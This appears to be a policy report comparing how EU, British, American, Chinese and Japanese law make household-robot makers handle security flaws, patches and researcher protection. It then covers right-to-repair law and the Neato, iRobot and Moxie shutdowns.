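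A mower that enters the market in February 2027, between the two start dates, will be too early for the CRA's support duty. But its maker could still have to pay compensation if it leaves a serious flaw unpatched and a hijacker uses that flaw to injure someone. It is less clear how courts will treat a flaw discovered after a robot's support period has ended.

The directive is less useful against spying because it covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not invasion of privacy alone. The Ecovacs owners whom strangers watched and insulted would have had to show another harm, such as a medically recognised psychological injury, or rely on data-protection law.

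### A robot kept offline

Some owners deliberately keep their robots offline and so miss security updates. The CRA doesn't require them to reconnect, and their decision would not by itself put the manufacturer in breach. The manufacturer must still publish information about fixed flaws and make the updates available. If someone were injured because the owner had not installed an update, the manufacturer would have a good defence.

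An offline robot may still be open to attack over Bluetooth, so its owner needs another way to install a fix, such as a phone app that downloads signed firmware and sends it to the robot. Annex I requires a secure way to distribute updates but doesn't specifically require one that works without a home internet connection. Under the ten-year availability rule, a mower left in a shed for six years should still be able to get the updates it missed once it reconnects.

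### An update that breaks a function

According to the recitals, a security update may change a product's functions or performance if its only purpose is to reduce risk. A manufacturer that can't secure its vacuum's remote video could therefore release an update that removes the feature, and it would not normally need to assess the vacuum again. Owners could refuse the update and accept the risk. Any claim for a refund would depend mainly on consumer-sales law.

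An update that accidentally stops a mower from cutting grass is different, because Annex I requires manufacturers to protect a product's essential functions. If the mower no longer meets the requirements after the update, the manufacturer must correct the problem immediately, or withdraw or recall the product. If the update disables collision detection and someone is hurt, the manufacturer could also be liable for the injury. Consumer organisations can bring collective cases over breaches of the CRA.

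These risks give manufacturers good reason to test firmware thoroughly, which can conflict with their duty to fix flaws without delay. For a serious flaw, a company could first block the exposed function on its server, as Yarbo did with its remote channel, and release the firmware fix after proper testing.

Adding a function can have greater legal consequences than removing one. If an update let a companion robot unlock the front door, and the manufacturer had not foreseen this in the original risk assessment, the update could count as a "substantial modification". The manufacturer would then have to reassess the changed parts of the robot and reconsider the support period, although Orrick notes that the period is not automatically extended.

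### A seller with no EU presence

The CRA applies to robots on the EU market wherever their manufacturers are based, but authorities may find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the EU. The law therefore also places duties on importers and shops. An importer must check that the manufacturer has assessed the robot, prepared the technical documents and stated when support ends. An importer that learns a robot doesn't comply must get the problem corrected or, where appropriate, withdraw or recall the product. Importers that break these rules face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

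An importer that sells a robot under its own brand takes on all the duties of a manufacturer, including security updates. Before rebranding another company's vacuum, it would need a contract guaranteeing access to fixes for the whole support period.

Direct sales are harder to control. If someone in Lyon orders a robot by post from a website outside the EU, there may be no importer. The CRA allows manufacturers to appoint an EU representative but does not require it. Other EU rules require radio equipment to have a responsible business in the EU, but a seller that ignores the CRA may ignore those rules too.

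Online marketplaces have no direct duties under the CRA if they only connect buyers with sellers, though according to the recitals they should "strive to cooperate" with the authorities. A marketplace that distributes the robot itself has the same duties as a shop, and one that sells it under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. The Product Liability Directive goes further and allows some injured people to claim against a warehouse company or marketplace when no manufacturer or importer in the EU can be held responsible.

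Authorities can buy robots under a false identity, test them and order unsafe models off the market. That protects future buyers, but existing owners would still need someone to write a patch.

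## Britain, the United States, China and Japan compared

The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to patch covers only robots sold in the EU. Britain makes manufacturers state how long they will supply security updates but lets them choose the length. The United States has no general federal law requiring patches for household robots. China requires manufacturers to report flaws to a ministry within two days and to fix them. Japan relies mainly on companies cooperating with a national coordinator. A manufacturer that sells the same robot in all of these countries can therefore face very different duties over one flaw.

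### Britain: a published end date, but no minimum

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) regime came into force on 29 April 2024. According to *Regulations*, a UK government guide for businesses, it covers consumer products that can connect to the internet or another network. Importers and shops have duties as well as manufacturers, and a company that sells another firm's robot vacuum under its own name counts as a manufacturer. Since February 2025 the regime has exempted some vehicles, including agricultural ones, but only if vehicle-approval rules already cover them, so a robot garden mower almost certainly still has to comply.

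In Britain, *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023) requires every password to be unique to the individual product or chosen by its user. Manufacturers can't number passwords in sequence, or derive them from serial numbers without proper encryption. A mower like Yarbo's, with the same administrator password in every machine, would break this rule. But the rule doesn't cover cryptographic keys, so it would not have prohibited the secret key that Unitree's robots shared, even though that key gave an attacker much the same power. It also doesn't require servers to check who owns a robot.

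Manufacturers must publish a contact for security reports and say when anyone who reports a flaw will receive an acknowledgement and progress updates. People must be able to get this information free, in English and without giving personal details. Most manufacturers in the survey by Panesar and colleagues gave no response times, so many companies would have to improve to comply. However, manufacturers choose the times themselves, and they don't have to promise not to sue the person who reports the flaw.

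The third duty is to publish a "defined support period", the minimum time for which the manufacturer will provide security updates, with an end date. On the manufacturer's own website, this date must be as prominent as the main product description. The manufacturer may later extend the period but may not shorten it.

Britain's regulations set no minimum support period. A company could sell a robot vacuum in December 2026 and lawfully promise updates only until June 2027. The regulations also set no deadline for fixing a particular flaw, so a manufacturer with a five-year support period could take most of a year to fix one without clearly breaking them. The consumer group Which? has called for minimum periods for different types of product and for duties on online marketplaces, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure*.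 The published end date still has some value, because buyers can use it to compare vacuums and the company can't quietly move it earlier.

Britain's national cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, says the maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with qualifying revenue above £250 million. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the rules. The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists five kinds of action OPSS can take, starting with a compliance notice that orders a business to correct a failure within a set time.

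There is little sign that OPSS has used these powers. The enforcement actions it published for April to September 2025 concern products such as glass, plywood and children's goods, and none falls under the PSTI regime. The list for the next six months has none either. Its closest entry to computing is a network cable, which OPSS took off sale because of its fire rating. OPSS may have persuaded some companies to comply without issuing a formal notice, but a manufacturer deciding how seriously to take the rules would find no published PSTI penalty for that year.

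The government has begun to review the regime. TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026) invited businesses to a meeting with officials on 14 August about costs, difficulties and possible improvements. The regulations require a first full report by April 2029.

### The United States: several partial substitutes

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has used that power against companies that sell badly secured products. In 2016 ASUS settled FTC charges that it had left serious flaws in its home routers and had not properly told customers about updates. The settlement required a security programme with independent audits for 20 years. In 2019 D-Link, which makes routers and home cameras, agreed to test its products for flaws before release, provide automatic updates and accept reports from researchers.

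Those terms resemble parts of the CRA, but each settlement covers one company and came after its products were in people's homes. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, only for breaking a later order. Its power to act against deceptive claims may be more useful for robots. Yarbo's assurance to Makris that his mower was secure, despite its hidden channel, is the sort of false claim the FTC can challenge.

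Since January 2020, California law has required connected devices sold there to have reasonable security features that suit their function and the information they collect. If someone can log in to a device from outside the home network, the manufacturer can satisfy the law by giving each unit a unique password or requiring the user to set a new one before first use. Only the state's attorney general and certain local government lawyers can enforce the law, so the owner of a hijacked robot cannot sue under it. The law sets no support period and doesn't require manufacturers to accept vulnerability reports or publish flaws.

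Companies also have a separate federal duty to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury. This might cover an emergency stop that a stranger can release remotely, but it would not cover a vacuum camera that a stranger can watch through, even if the family found that distressing.

CISA gives owners better technical information than these laws require companies to provide. Its advisory on Ecovacs base stations lists seven models or series and the firmware version each one needs. But CISA attributes that list to Ecovacs, and the agency has no general power to make a private company provide these details or write a patch. Its binding directives apply to federal agencies. When a manufacturer doesn't cooperate, CISA can warn owners but can recommend little beyond disconnecting the robot.

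The Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label meant to help shoppers choose safer wireless devices. It is run by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment. The scheme had barely started when the FCC investigated the Chinese links of UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to lead it. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports that the agency paused the programme in June 2025 and that UL Solutions stepped down on 19 December. CTIA Certification, which was also due to award the labels, had withdrawn in August, according to the FCC.

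In *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026), the FCC named a new lead administrator for its voluntary labelling scheme on 13 April. Its staff were still reviewing the first proposed standards and had not yet put them out for public comment. Robot makers therefore had no approved test to pass, more than two years after the FCC created the scheme. The finished label would not help with the worst manufacturers, because they would not have to apply for it.

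Some American restrictions depend on where a product was made, regardless of how secure it is. In December 2025 the FCC stopped approving most new models of foreign-made drones on national-security grounds, which affected DJI most. A similar rule for household robots would address the fear that a foreign government could use them for spying. It would not fix the robots already in American homes, and a manufacturer shut out of the market would have less commercial reason to keep patching them.

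### China: the ministry hears first

Ecovacs, Unitree, DJI and Yarbo are Chinese companies, so China's rules apply to them wherever their customers live. The main ones are the *Provisions on the Administration of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, which took effect on 1 September 2021. They remain part of the country's cybersecurity framework, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

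*Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) summarises manufacturers' duties under China's rules. A manufacturer must keep a channel open for reports and store records of them for at least six months. A manufacturer that learns of a flaw must check it immediately, assess the damage and organise a repair "in a timely manner". It must tell the supplier if the flaw is in a bought-in part, and users if they need to install new firmware or take other precautions. The rules also encourage manufacturers to reward finders.

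The manufacturer must report the flaw within two days to a platform run by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Unlike the CRA's 24-hour duty, this duty applies even if no one has used the flaw in an attack, so it also covers flaws known only to the finder and the manufacturer.

Laflamme's reports about the Go2 robot dog show how early the ministry can learn of a flaw. Unitree's security team had reproduced both of his attacks by 18 November 2025. Even if the two-day deadline started only then, Unitree had to report to the ministry by 20 November, 96 days before it released the corrected firmware. It isn't publicly known whether it did.

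China also bars people who find a flaw from publishing it before the manufacturer has acted on it. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess the case with the manufacturer and report to the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which then handle publication. They may not release tools made for attacks or exaggerate the danger, and they must publish protective measures along with the flaw. During major national events, they need the Ministry of Public Security's approval to publish any flaw.

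China's rules also forbid finders from giving unpublished details of a vulnerability to anyone abroad except the product's manufacturer. A researcher in Shanghai who found a flaw in a Shark vacuum could report it to SharkNinja in Massachusetts. If SharkNinja didn't answer, the researcher could not take the usual next step of giving the details to CISA or to a foreign company that issues CVE numbers.

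A manufacturer that refuses to correct a breach, or causes serious harm through one, can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The maximum, about $70,000, is small for a company the size of DJI. Such a company may worry more about damaging its relations with the government. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) cites a press report that regulators suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership after it failed to report a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software.

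### Early warning or an intelligence source?

China's official aim is to protect users. According to Mok's *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021), a legal summary, manufacturers' duties are meant to ensure that flaws are patched promptly and disclosed reasonably, and to help users take precautions. Central reporting can help by revealing a flaw in a part that many brands share, as it can under the CRA, and limits on publishing flaws give owners time to install a fix.

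Critics fear that Chinese intelligence agencies learn of the flaws first and exploit them. Cary and Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the industry ministry must share vulnerability reports with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency centre. They also found that partners in CNCERT/CC's database can see the reports. These partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and a company that has worked for the military.

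This is good evidence that intelligence officers can obtain the reports, but it doesn't show what they do with any particular one. On how the reports are used, Cary and Del Rosso cite a 2022 Microsoft study, which found that hacking groups based in China were using more previously unknown flaws and that the new rules were a "likely" cause. They add that less than a year of data doesn't establish a trend. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states outright that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. *China* (2024), by the French security firm Intrinsec, treats vulnerabilities as a strategic resource for the Chinese state but describes the regulation's impact as "relativised".

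None of these works documents spying through a flaw in a household robot, and no such case is public. Phones, routers and office software would usually be more valuable targets. The concern is still reasonable, because a vacuum in a diplomat's home has a camera and a floor plan, and an unpatched flaw would give an intelligence agency access without the manufacturer's help.

The official justification also doesn't explain the speed and breadth of the duty very well. A ministry that only wanted companies to fix their products could ask for notice of a flaw and a repair date, then collect the details later. The rules also didn't produce quick repairs in the cases that became public. They were already in force during Ecovacs' long delay over its Bluetooth flaw and Unitree's over UniPwn.

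Publicity seems to have influenced both companies more than the legal duty did, and China's rules restrict such publicity. If Giese and Luedtke had worked in China, they could not lawfully have presented unpatched Ecovacs flaws at a hacker congress without going through the authorities. Chinese robot makers therefore face public criticism of unfixed flaws mostly from foreigners.

China also has a national standard on information security for service robots, GB/T 45502, published in 2025. The "T" means it is recommended, so a manufacturer can sell a robot without following it unless a contract or another rule requires it. It could still matter if large retailers or public buyers start to ask for it.

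### Japan: a coordinator and a robot importer

Japan has run a voluntary partnership between government and industry since July 2004. People who find flaws can report them to the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government-backed body. JPCERT/CC, the national coordination centre, works with the manufacturer on a fix and a publication date. By the end of 2023 the partnership had received 18,663 reports about software products and web applications, according to IPA's *情報システム等の脆弱性情報の取扱いに関する研究会* (2024).

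Japan's partnership rests on a 2017 notice from the economy ministry (METI), *ソフトウエア製品等の脆弱性関連情報に関する取扱規程*, amended in June 2024. The notice covers general-purpose software and hardware that contains it, which should include most robots. It recommends how finders, coordinators and manufacturers should act. A company that ignores a report can embarrass itself, but it doesn't break a legal duty to patch.

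*Multiple vulnerabilities in DEEBOT PRO M1, DEEBOT PRO K1VAC and ECOVACS PRO*, published on Japan's public advisory site, JVN, on 31 July 2026, describes flaws in two Ecovacs cleaning robots and their phone app. It lists nine new CVE numbers and one from 2021 for a flaw in a third-party cellular modem. An attacker could have read a robot's floor map and logs, and in one case operated the robot without logging in. The highest CVSS 3.1 severity score was 8.1.

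Hellohas Robotics, which supplies the robots in Japan, reported the flaws to Ecovacs and coordinated the response. It then contacted JPCERT/CC so that users would learn of the solutions through the public site. By the time the advisory came out, Hellohas said it had notified every user and updated every affected robot, which no manufacturer in the earlier cases has claimed to have done.

Hellohas may have released the fixes four months before the advisory. INCIBE-CERT's *CVE-2026-66409* links to a Hellohas update notice with 31 March 2026 in its web address. If the fixes went out then, Hellohas had four months to reach its customers before attackers could read the details. But the claim that every robot has the update comes from Hellohas, and the advisory doesn't describe any outside check.

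Ecovacs developed these robots, the DEEBOT PRO line, for commercial cleaning in places such as offices and shops, not for households. That probably made patching much easier, because a supplier of commercial machines usually knows who its customers are and may service the robots itself. A company that sells vacuums through online shops often has no address for the owner, and it can't send a technician to thousands of flats. The case is therefore good evidence that Japan's coordination system can handle robot flaws, but weaker evidence that it would get a patch onto every household vacuum.

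The Hellohas case also shows that a local importer can take responsibility for reports and for contacting users, even though another company, Ecovacs, wrote the software. Hellohas appears to have done this without a legal order, whereas European importers will have some comparable duties under the CRA.

Japan also has a voluntary security label for connected products, JC-STAR. At the lowest level, manufacturers assess their own products. The UK government accepts a current label of that level as proof that a product meets all three PSTI requirements. It also accepts Singapore's label. A robot maker could therefore do one assessment for Japan and use it to sell in Britain. This saves money, but any weakness in the Japanese assessment also affects robots sold in Britain.

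### What protects the person who finds the flaw

Researchers who open a robot they own and test it on their own network run little legal risk under most computer-crime laws. The risk grows when the test reaches someone else's computer, including the manufacturer's servers. Flaws in those servers are therefore the hardest to investigate lawfully, although they expose the most robots. Copyright law can also restrict work on a robot's software, though it has its own exemptions.

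Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly access a computer without authorisation, and good intentions are not a defence. Someone in Britain who collected data from thousands of strangers' vacuums, as Azdoufal did, would risk prosecution even if they only wanted the flaw fixed. Security companies have campaigned for years for such a defence, and in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one.

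The American equivalent, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has no such defence either, but the US Justice Department told its prosecutors in May 2022 not to bring charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher must try to avoid harming people and use the results mainly to improve security. Driving a stranger's mower while it is working, as Makris did in New York, would be harder to defend under that policy than testing a mower with its owner's consent. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a state could still bring charges under its own law and a company could still sue.

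Japan's 1999 law against unauthorised access has no specific exception for research. Someone who reports a vulnerability through IPA shows good faith and has an official body to deal with the company, but reporting does not make an unlawful test lawful.

China's 2021 rules give no general protection to people who find flaws. Duan and Xie explain that a person who unlawfully collects or publishes information about flaws can be detained for up to five days, or up to 15 in serious cases. The person can also be fined. A finder who reports privately to the manufacturer and stays silent is fairly safe, but one who loses patience and goes public faces much more legal risk than in the other three countries.

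Under most of these laws, access is unlawful only if it is unauthorised, so a manufacturer's disclosure policy that clearly authorises testing can protect a finder better than the statute does. SharkNinja's newer policy and Yarbo's offer that protection only on strict conditions. Britain could close much of this gap in protection without changing its criminal law by requiring manufacturers to include a fair authorisation for research on the contact page they already have to publish.

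### One flaw under five sets of rules

Suppose a Chinese company sells the same robot vacuum in Britain, the United States, China, Japan and the EU, and all the units enter the market in January 2028. On a Monday morning that June, a researcher proves to the company that any phone within Bluetooth range can turn on the camera. Nobody has used the flaw maliciously, and a firmware fix will take two months.

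By Wednesday morning the company must report the flaw to the ministry in Beijing, but it doesn't yet have to tell any authority in London, Washington, Tokyo or Brussels. For two months, the Chinese government could know about a way into British and American homes that those countries' governments had not heard of. If attackers start using the flaw in July, the company will have 24 hours to warn the European authorities, but it will still have no duty to tell the British or American ones about the flaw itself. Data-protection laws may require a separate report if someone has taken personal information.

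The company will probably write one firmware fix and offer it everywhere, since withholding it from some countries would save almost nothing. Owners outside the EU may therefore benefit from the CRA, but they couldn't insist on getting the fix. A company that planned to abandon the model could lawfully stop issuing fixes sooner in Britain than in France if its published end date for support had passed.

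| Place | Whom the company must tell, and when | Is a patch compulsory? | For how long? | What protects the finder from prosecution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A national response team and ENISA within 24 hours, but only once attackers use the flaw; then affected users, with no fixed deadline | Yes, "without delay" | Usually at least five years | National laws, which vary; the CRA only encourages protection |
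| Britain | No authority under the PSTI regime | No deadline or explicit duty for a particular flaw | Until the date the company publishes, with no minimum | No research defence in the Computer Misuse Act; the company's permission helps |
| United States | No general duty; the product-safety regulator within 24 hours if a defect could cause serious injury | No general duty, though the FTC can act against unfair neglect | No set period | Justice Department policy, which binds only federal prosecutors |
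| China | The industry ministry within two days, attack or no attack; users if they need to act | Yes, "in a timely manner" | No fixed minimum in the 2021 rules | No general protection; early publication can bring penalties |
| Japan | No authority by law; JPCERT/CC coordinates voluntarily | No, only recommended | No set period | No specific research exception; the company's permission helps |

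## Right to repair and robots whose maker has gone

A duty to patch a robot does little for the owner once the manufacturer has gone out of business or stopped supporting the model. The owner can then repair the robot, pay someone else to do it, or stop using it. Right-to-repair laws offer limited help because the main European one doesn't cover robot vacuums, and American copyright law restricts the tools an owner would need.

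### The EU repair directive

EU countries have had to apply the repair directive, Directive (EU) 2024/1799, since 31 July 2026. It requires manufacturers of certain products to repair them on request, even after the seller's guarantee has ended (European Parliament and Council, 2024). Manufacturers can charge a reasonable price, and they can refuse if repair is impossible, but not merely because a part is expensive. If the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no representative there, the importer must do the repair, or the distributor if there is no importer.

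The directive also bans contract terms, hardware and software that impede repair, unless "legitimate and objective factors" justify them. It gives intellectual property as an example and doesn't mention cybersecurity, though a manufacturer would surely argue that security counts. Independent repairers may use second-hand, compatible and 3D-printed parts if they are safe and lawful.

These duties apply only to products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex II, and only as far as each law sets repair requirements. The annex includes washing machines, phones and welding equipment. Its entry for vacuum cleaners refers to *Commission Regulation (EU) No 666/2013* (2013), but Article 1(2) of that regulation excludes battery-operated and robot vacuum cleaners. An owner therefore can't use the directive to make Ecovacs or DJI repair a robot vacuum. Mowers, companion robots and humanoids have no entry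 of their own.

For ordinary corded vacuums, the 2013 regulation requires manufacturers to give professionals information on taking the machine apart without damaging it, and requires the motor to last at least 500 hours. It has no rules on spare parts or software.

The list can grow because the Commission must add a new repairability law within 12 months of its publication. It added heaters through *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2026/74* (2026). The Commission's draft regulation, *ecodesign requirements for vacuum cleaners* (2023), would replace the 2013 rules and include robot vacuums. The consumer groups BEUC and ANEC (2024) welcomed the wider scope but called the criteria for a proposed repair score "extremely low". The EU's legal database still lists the 2013 regulation as in force.

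The draft may also be out of date. In a companion draft on energy labels, the European Commission (2023) left out robot mops and robots that both vacuum and mop. The final repair rules would not cover many current models if they made the same exclusion. Davis (2026) reports in *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000* that most of the five Roombas iRobot launched in America in July 2026 can mop.

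The directive does help robot owners in one way, by changing the seller's guarantee for all consumer goods. Sellers are liable for at least two years for defects that existed at delivery. If the buyer chooses repair over replacement, the guarantee is now extended once by 12 months. For example, if a vacuum is delivered in September 2026 and a faulty wheel motor fails in March 2028, repairing it extends the guarantee from September 2028 to September 2029.

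Vacuum cleaners must also have replaceable batteries from 18 February 2027, according to the campaign group Right to Repair Europe (2025). This requirement comes from the EU's Batteries Regulation, which also bans software that blocks compatible replacements. These rules can keep an otherwise working robot vacuum in use when its battery wears out, but they won't help anyone repair insecure firmware.

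### Parts and tools in American states

Several American states go further than the EU on robots. California's Right to Repair Act took effect in July 2024 and covers electronics and appliances made since July 2021. Its broad wording probably includes robot vacuums. Manufacturers must offer parts, tools and documentation to owners and repair shops on fair terms. If a product's wholesale price is $100 or more, they must do so for at least seven years after they stop making the model.

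Oregon also bans parts pairing, in which software ties a component to one machine and rejects or degrades a replacement. A robot that rejected a genuine camera from another unit could break this rule. The ban covers products made since January 2025. Colorado and Washington have had similar bans since January 2026. New York's earlier law is much less useful here because it excludes home appliances with built-in electronics.

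The state laws have security exceptions. In California, a manufacturer need not supply anything that would override an anti-theft lock without the permission of the owner who set it. This sensible limit stops a thief from using repair tools to unlock a stolen mower. New York's exception is wider. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to remove manufacturers' duty to supply passwords and other means of overriding security features.

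None of these laws requires a manufacturer to write a new security patch. A right to buy parts and tools is also of little use once no company is left to sell them.

### Copyright law and software locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, may restrict owners who try to repair their robots themselves. It prohibits breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Firmware is a copyrighted work, so the ban can apply to someone who only wants to repair a robot vacuum, not copy its software.

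The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years on the Copyright Office's advice. The current ones took effect on 28 October 2024 and will lapse in October 2027 unless the Librarian renews them. Two of them matter most for home robots.

The repair exemption covers software in consumer devices when breaking the lock is necessary to diagnose, maintain or repair the device. Repair means returning the device to its original specifications, including any changes to them that the manufacturer authorised. Making a vacuum accept a replacement camera would fit that definition. Adding a new function fits it poorly, so Sammy Azdoufal would have had a weak case for applying the exemption to his plan to steer his Romo with a gamepad.

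It is less clear whether an owner may break a digital lock to replace a closed cloud service. App control was part of the original product, which favours the owner, but a home server provides it in a new way. The rule is clearer for video games because a separate exemption, which has no equivalent for robots, lets players restore some games for personal play after the publisher shuts down a server the game needs.

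Under the other exemption, people may break digital locks for good-faith security research on a device they lawfully acquired. They must work in a setting designed to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve security. The exemption covers correcting a flaw as well as finding one, so owners have some protection when they patch their own robots, but it does not protect them under computer-crime law.

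The main limit on these exemptions is that they cover breaking a lock, but not making, selling or sharing tools designed mainly for that purpose. A different part of Section 1201 bans those activities, and the Librarian has no power to lift that ban. A skilled owner may therefore unlock a vacuum lawfully but still take a legal risk by publishing the program for everyone else with the same model. A repair shop may do the work for a customer but can't simply buy a tool made for the job. The statute has narrow permanent exceptions for some security-testing and compatibility tools.

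In practice, the exemptions mostly help people with enough skill to write their own tools.

### When a security lock also shuts out the owner

The most important lock on a robot is signed firmware. The manufacturer signs each update with a secret key, and the robot checks the signature before it installs anything. This check stops an attacker from loading altered software, which the HOBOT window cleaner would have accepted. It also stops the owner from loading software the manufacturer hasn't approved, even to fix a known flaw.

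Some owners get around this by exploiting vulnerabilities in their own robots. Valetudo, free software that replaces the manufacturer's cloud on certain robot vacuums, needs administrator access, which owners of many models can get only through a vulnerability. Patching it can therefore take away the owner's control. For example, Ecovacs' 2025 fix for a predictable administrator password protects against a dishonest repairer, but the old password could also have let owners inspect their own machines.

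Manufacturers have serious reasons to keep robots locked. Someone who alters a mower's software might disable its collision sensor and injure a neighbour, who would probably blame the manufacturer. A previous owner could install spying software on a companion robot before selling it to a family. Repair tools that can install any firmware would also help attackers if the tools leaked.

Repair advocates reply that locks have not prevented the worst failures. Yarbo's shared password and DJI's missing ownership check were the companies' own mistakes, and outsiders found them by examining robots. Locking those robots more tightly would have made the mistakes harder to find but would not have fixed them. In 2021 the FTC told Congress it had found little evidence to support manufacturers' justifications for repair restrictions. That finding carries less weight for a machine with blades, because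 the agency looked mainly at products such as phones and cars.

The advocates are right that owners need a way in, but the manufacturers are right that it shouldn't work remotely. Some phones already show how to manage both. Google's Pixel phones let many owners unlock the software, but unlocking erases the stored data and the phone then shows a warning whenever it starts. A robot could use a similar process:

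1. The owner puts the robot on its dock and holds down a button inside the casing.
2. The robot erases its maps, Wi-Fi password and account details.
3. It accepts a signing key that the owner has created, then locks again, so that only software signed with that key will install.
4. It shows a permanent warning that it no longer runs the manufacturer's software.

An attacker working over Bluetooth or through the cloud can't press the button, and a burglar who pressed it would find no stored data afterwards. The warning could also alert the family or a later buyer. The emergency stop and blade cut-off should run on a separate controller that stays locked, so that a mower's owner could replace the navigation software without being able to remove the protection for people nearby.

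This design requires the manufacturer to build and test an extra process, and some owners will break their robots. The manufacturer could reasonably refuse to cover damage caused by an owner's software. Unitree's EDU edition of the Go2 is a poorer compromise, because it gives owners programming access but probably leaves them with a known flaw.

### Neato: a promise that ended early

Neato Robotics made robot vacuums in the United States. Vorwerk, a German appliance company, bought it in 2017, closed it in May 2023 and promised to keep its cloud running for five more years. heise online's *Vorwerk shuts down Neato cloud* reports that Vorwerk took on a team of 14 people in Milan to do this.

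Neato's cloud service lasted about half that time. On 6 October 2025, Neato Robotics' *Announcement* (2025) told owners that the company was phasing it out. Engadget's *Shuttered robot vacuum maker Neato is ending cloud services sooner than planned* quotes an email that put the phase-out in the last quarter of the year, and Tech Edition's *Neato cloud shutdown leaves robot vacuums limited to manual operation* (2025) gives 18 November as the last day of app control. Owners can still press a button to clean the whole house, but they have lost schedules and maps. Other home-automation software could not get around the shutdown. Home Assistant's *Neato Botvac* explains that its link to the robots depended on Neato's online service and that new users can no longer set it up.

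Vorwerk blamed security and regulation, saying the old system could no longer meet modern requirements. This explanation has some merit, since the DJI and Shark cases show how much a faulty cloud can expose, and closing one permanently removes that route of attack. But Vorwerk did not name a law that required the shutdown, and the Cyber Resilience Act's support duty won't apply to robots sold before December 2027. Money probably also played a part, since updating a cloud for a discontinued brand brings in no new sales, although the company denied acting out of "convenience or incapacity".

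By early March 2026, almost 4,700 people had signed a petition asking Vorwerk to restore the service, publish the source code or allow local control. One owner told heise online that his two robots were now worth 18 euros each. Vorwerk said it had considered publishing the code but rejected the idea for now, citing the work of separating other companies' intellectual property, legal questions about robots still under warranty, and overlaps with its own products.

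In April, Vorwerk offered European customers a new Kobold VR7 for free in exchange for their Neato if they had bought the Neato since May 2023 and actively used its cloud features, according to Neato Robotics' *Vorwerk launches voluntary exchange program for Neato customers in Europe*. Vorwerk called this voluntary and "without any legal obligation". That is debatable for the newest robots, because EU sales law can make the seller liable when a connected product loses a promised digital service within two years of delivery. The offer was generous to those who qualified, but it excluded American owners and anyone who had bought a robot before the closure.

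### iRobot: a bankruptcy with a buyer

iRobot, the American company behind the Roomba, filed for bankruptcy on 14 December 2025. It had 42% of the US robot-vacuum market, according to Liebergall (2025), in *Roomba bites the dust*, so a shutdown would have affected far more homes than Neato's did. In the worst case, Liebergall explains, Roombas would have kept cleaning but lost the app and the cloud.

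When iRobot filed for bankruptcy, it had already agreed to sell itself to Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that built most of its robots and had lent it money. WBUR (2025) reported that iRobot told customers to expect no disruption to the app or product support. The sale closed on 23 January 2026, 40 days after the filing, and Picea now owns the whole company.

The sale raised a different concern because a Chinese owner was taking over a company that held data from American homes. iRobot (2026) says it set up a separate American subsidiary, iRobot Safe, to protect that data, with its own data security officer and a board of US citizens. This could limit the new owner's access, but iRobot has only promised to run the company this way, and its announcement includes no outside audit. In the announcement, iRobot also doesn't say how long older Roombas will receive patches.

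Roomba owners were lucky that their manufacturer's largest supplier wanted the brand. Bankruptcy law did not guarantee that outcome, and someone who bought a Roomba in November 2025 had no good way to predict it.

### Moxie: local software from a closing company

The American company Embodied made Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children. Families of autistic children used it to help the children practise social skills. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because its lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute.

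Embodied first told parents, in its *Closing FAQs*, that Moxie would stop working, probably within days, and that nobody could replicate the robot's cloud services locally. It offered no general refunds and ended all warranties. Its terms of service allowed it to end the service at any time without notice.

Slashdot's *Startup Set To Brick $800 Kids Robot Is Trying To Open Source* describes Embodied's plan for OpenMoxie, software that lets a computer in the home take over from the company's servers. Embodied had previously said this was impossible. In January 2025, its *OpenMoxie Release* announced that the software was available. To use it, owners had to install a final update before the cloud closed at the end of the month. The update could take an hour, and robots could not get it after the closure.

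The software gave families a chance to keep using a robot that would otherwise have stopped working. But parents had to set up the server themselves, and Embodied offered no support, maintenance or patches. If someone finds a flaw in Moxie now, volunteers may be able to fix the home server, but no company has a duty to fix the robot. A family that keeps one should put it on a separate network and block outside connections it doesn't need.

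Losing the robot also upset some children in a way that losing a vacuum's map does not. *I don’t Want You to Die* (2025) cites research in which children consistently describe companion robots as best friends and family members. Longreads' *What Happens When a Kid’s Robot Best Friend Dies?* (2026) quotes a child who cried, "I don't want her to leave." Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rip Moxie* that companies carefully design the start of such relationships and give far less attention to their end. Parents of Moxie users had to explain the shutdown as well as handle the technical work.

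| | Neato | iRobot | Moxie |
|---|---|---|---|
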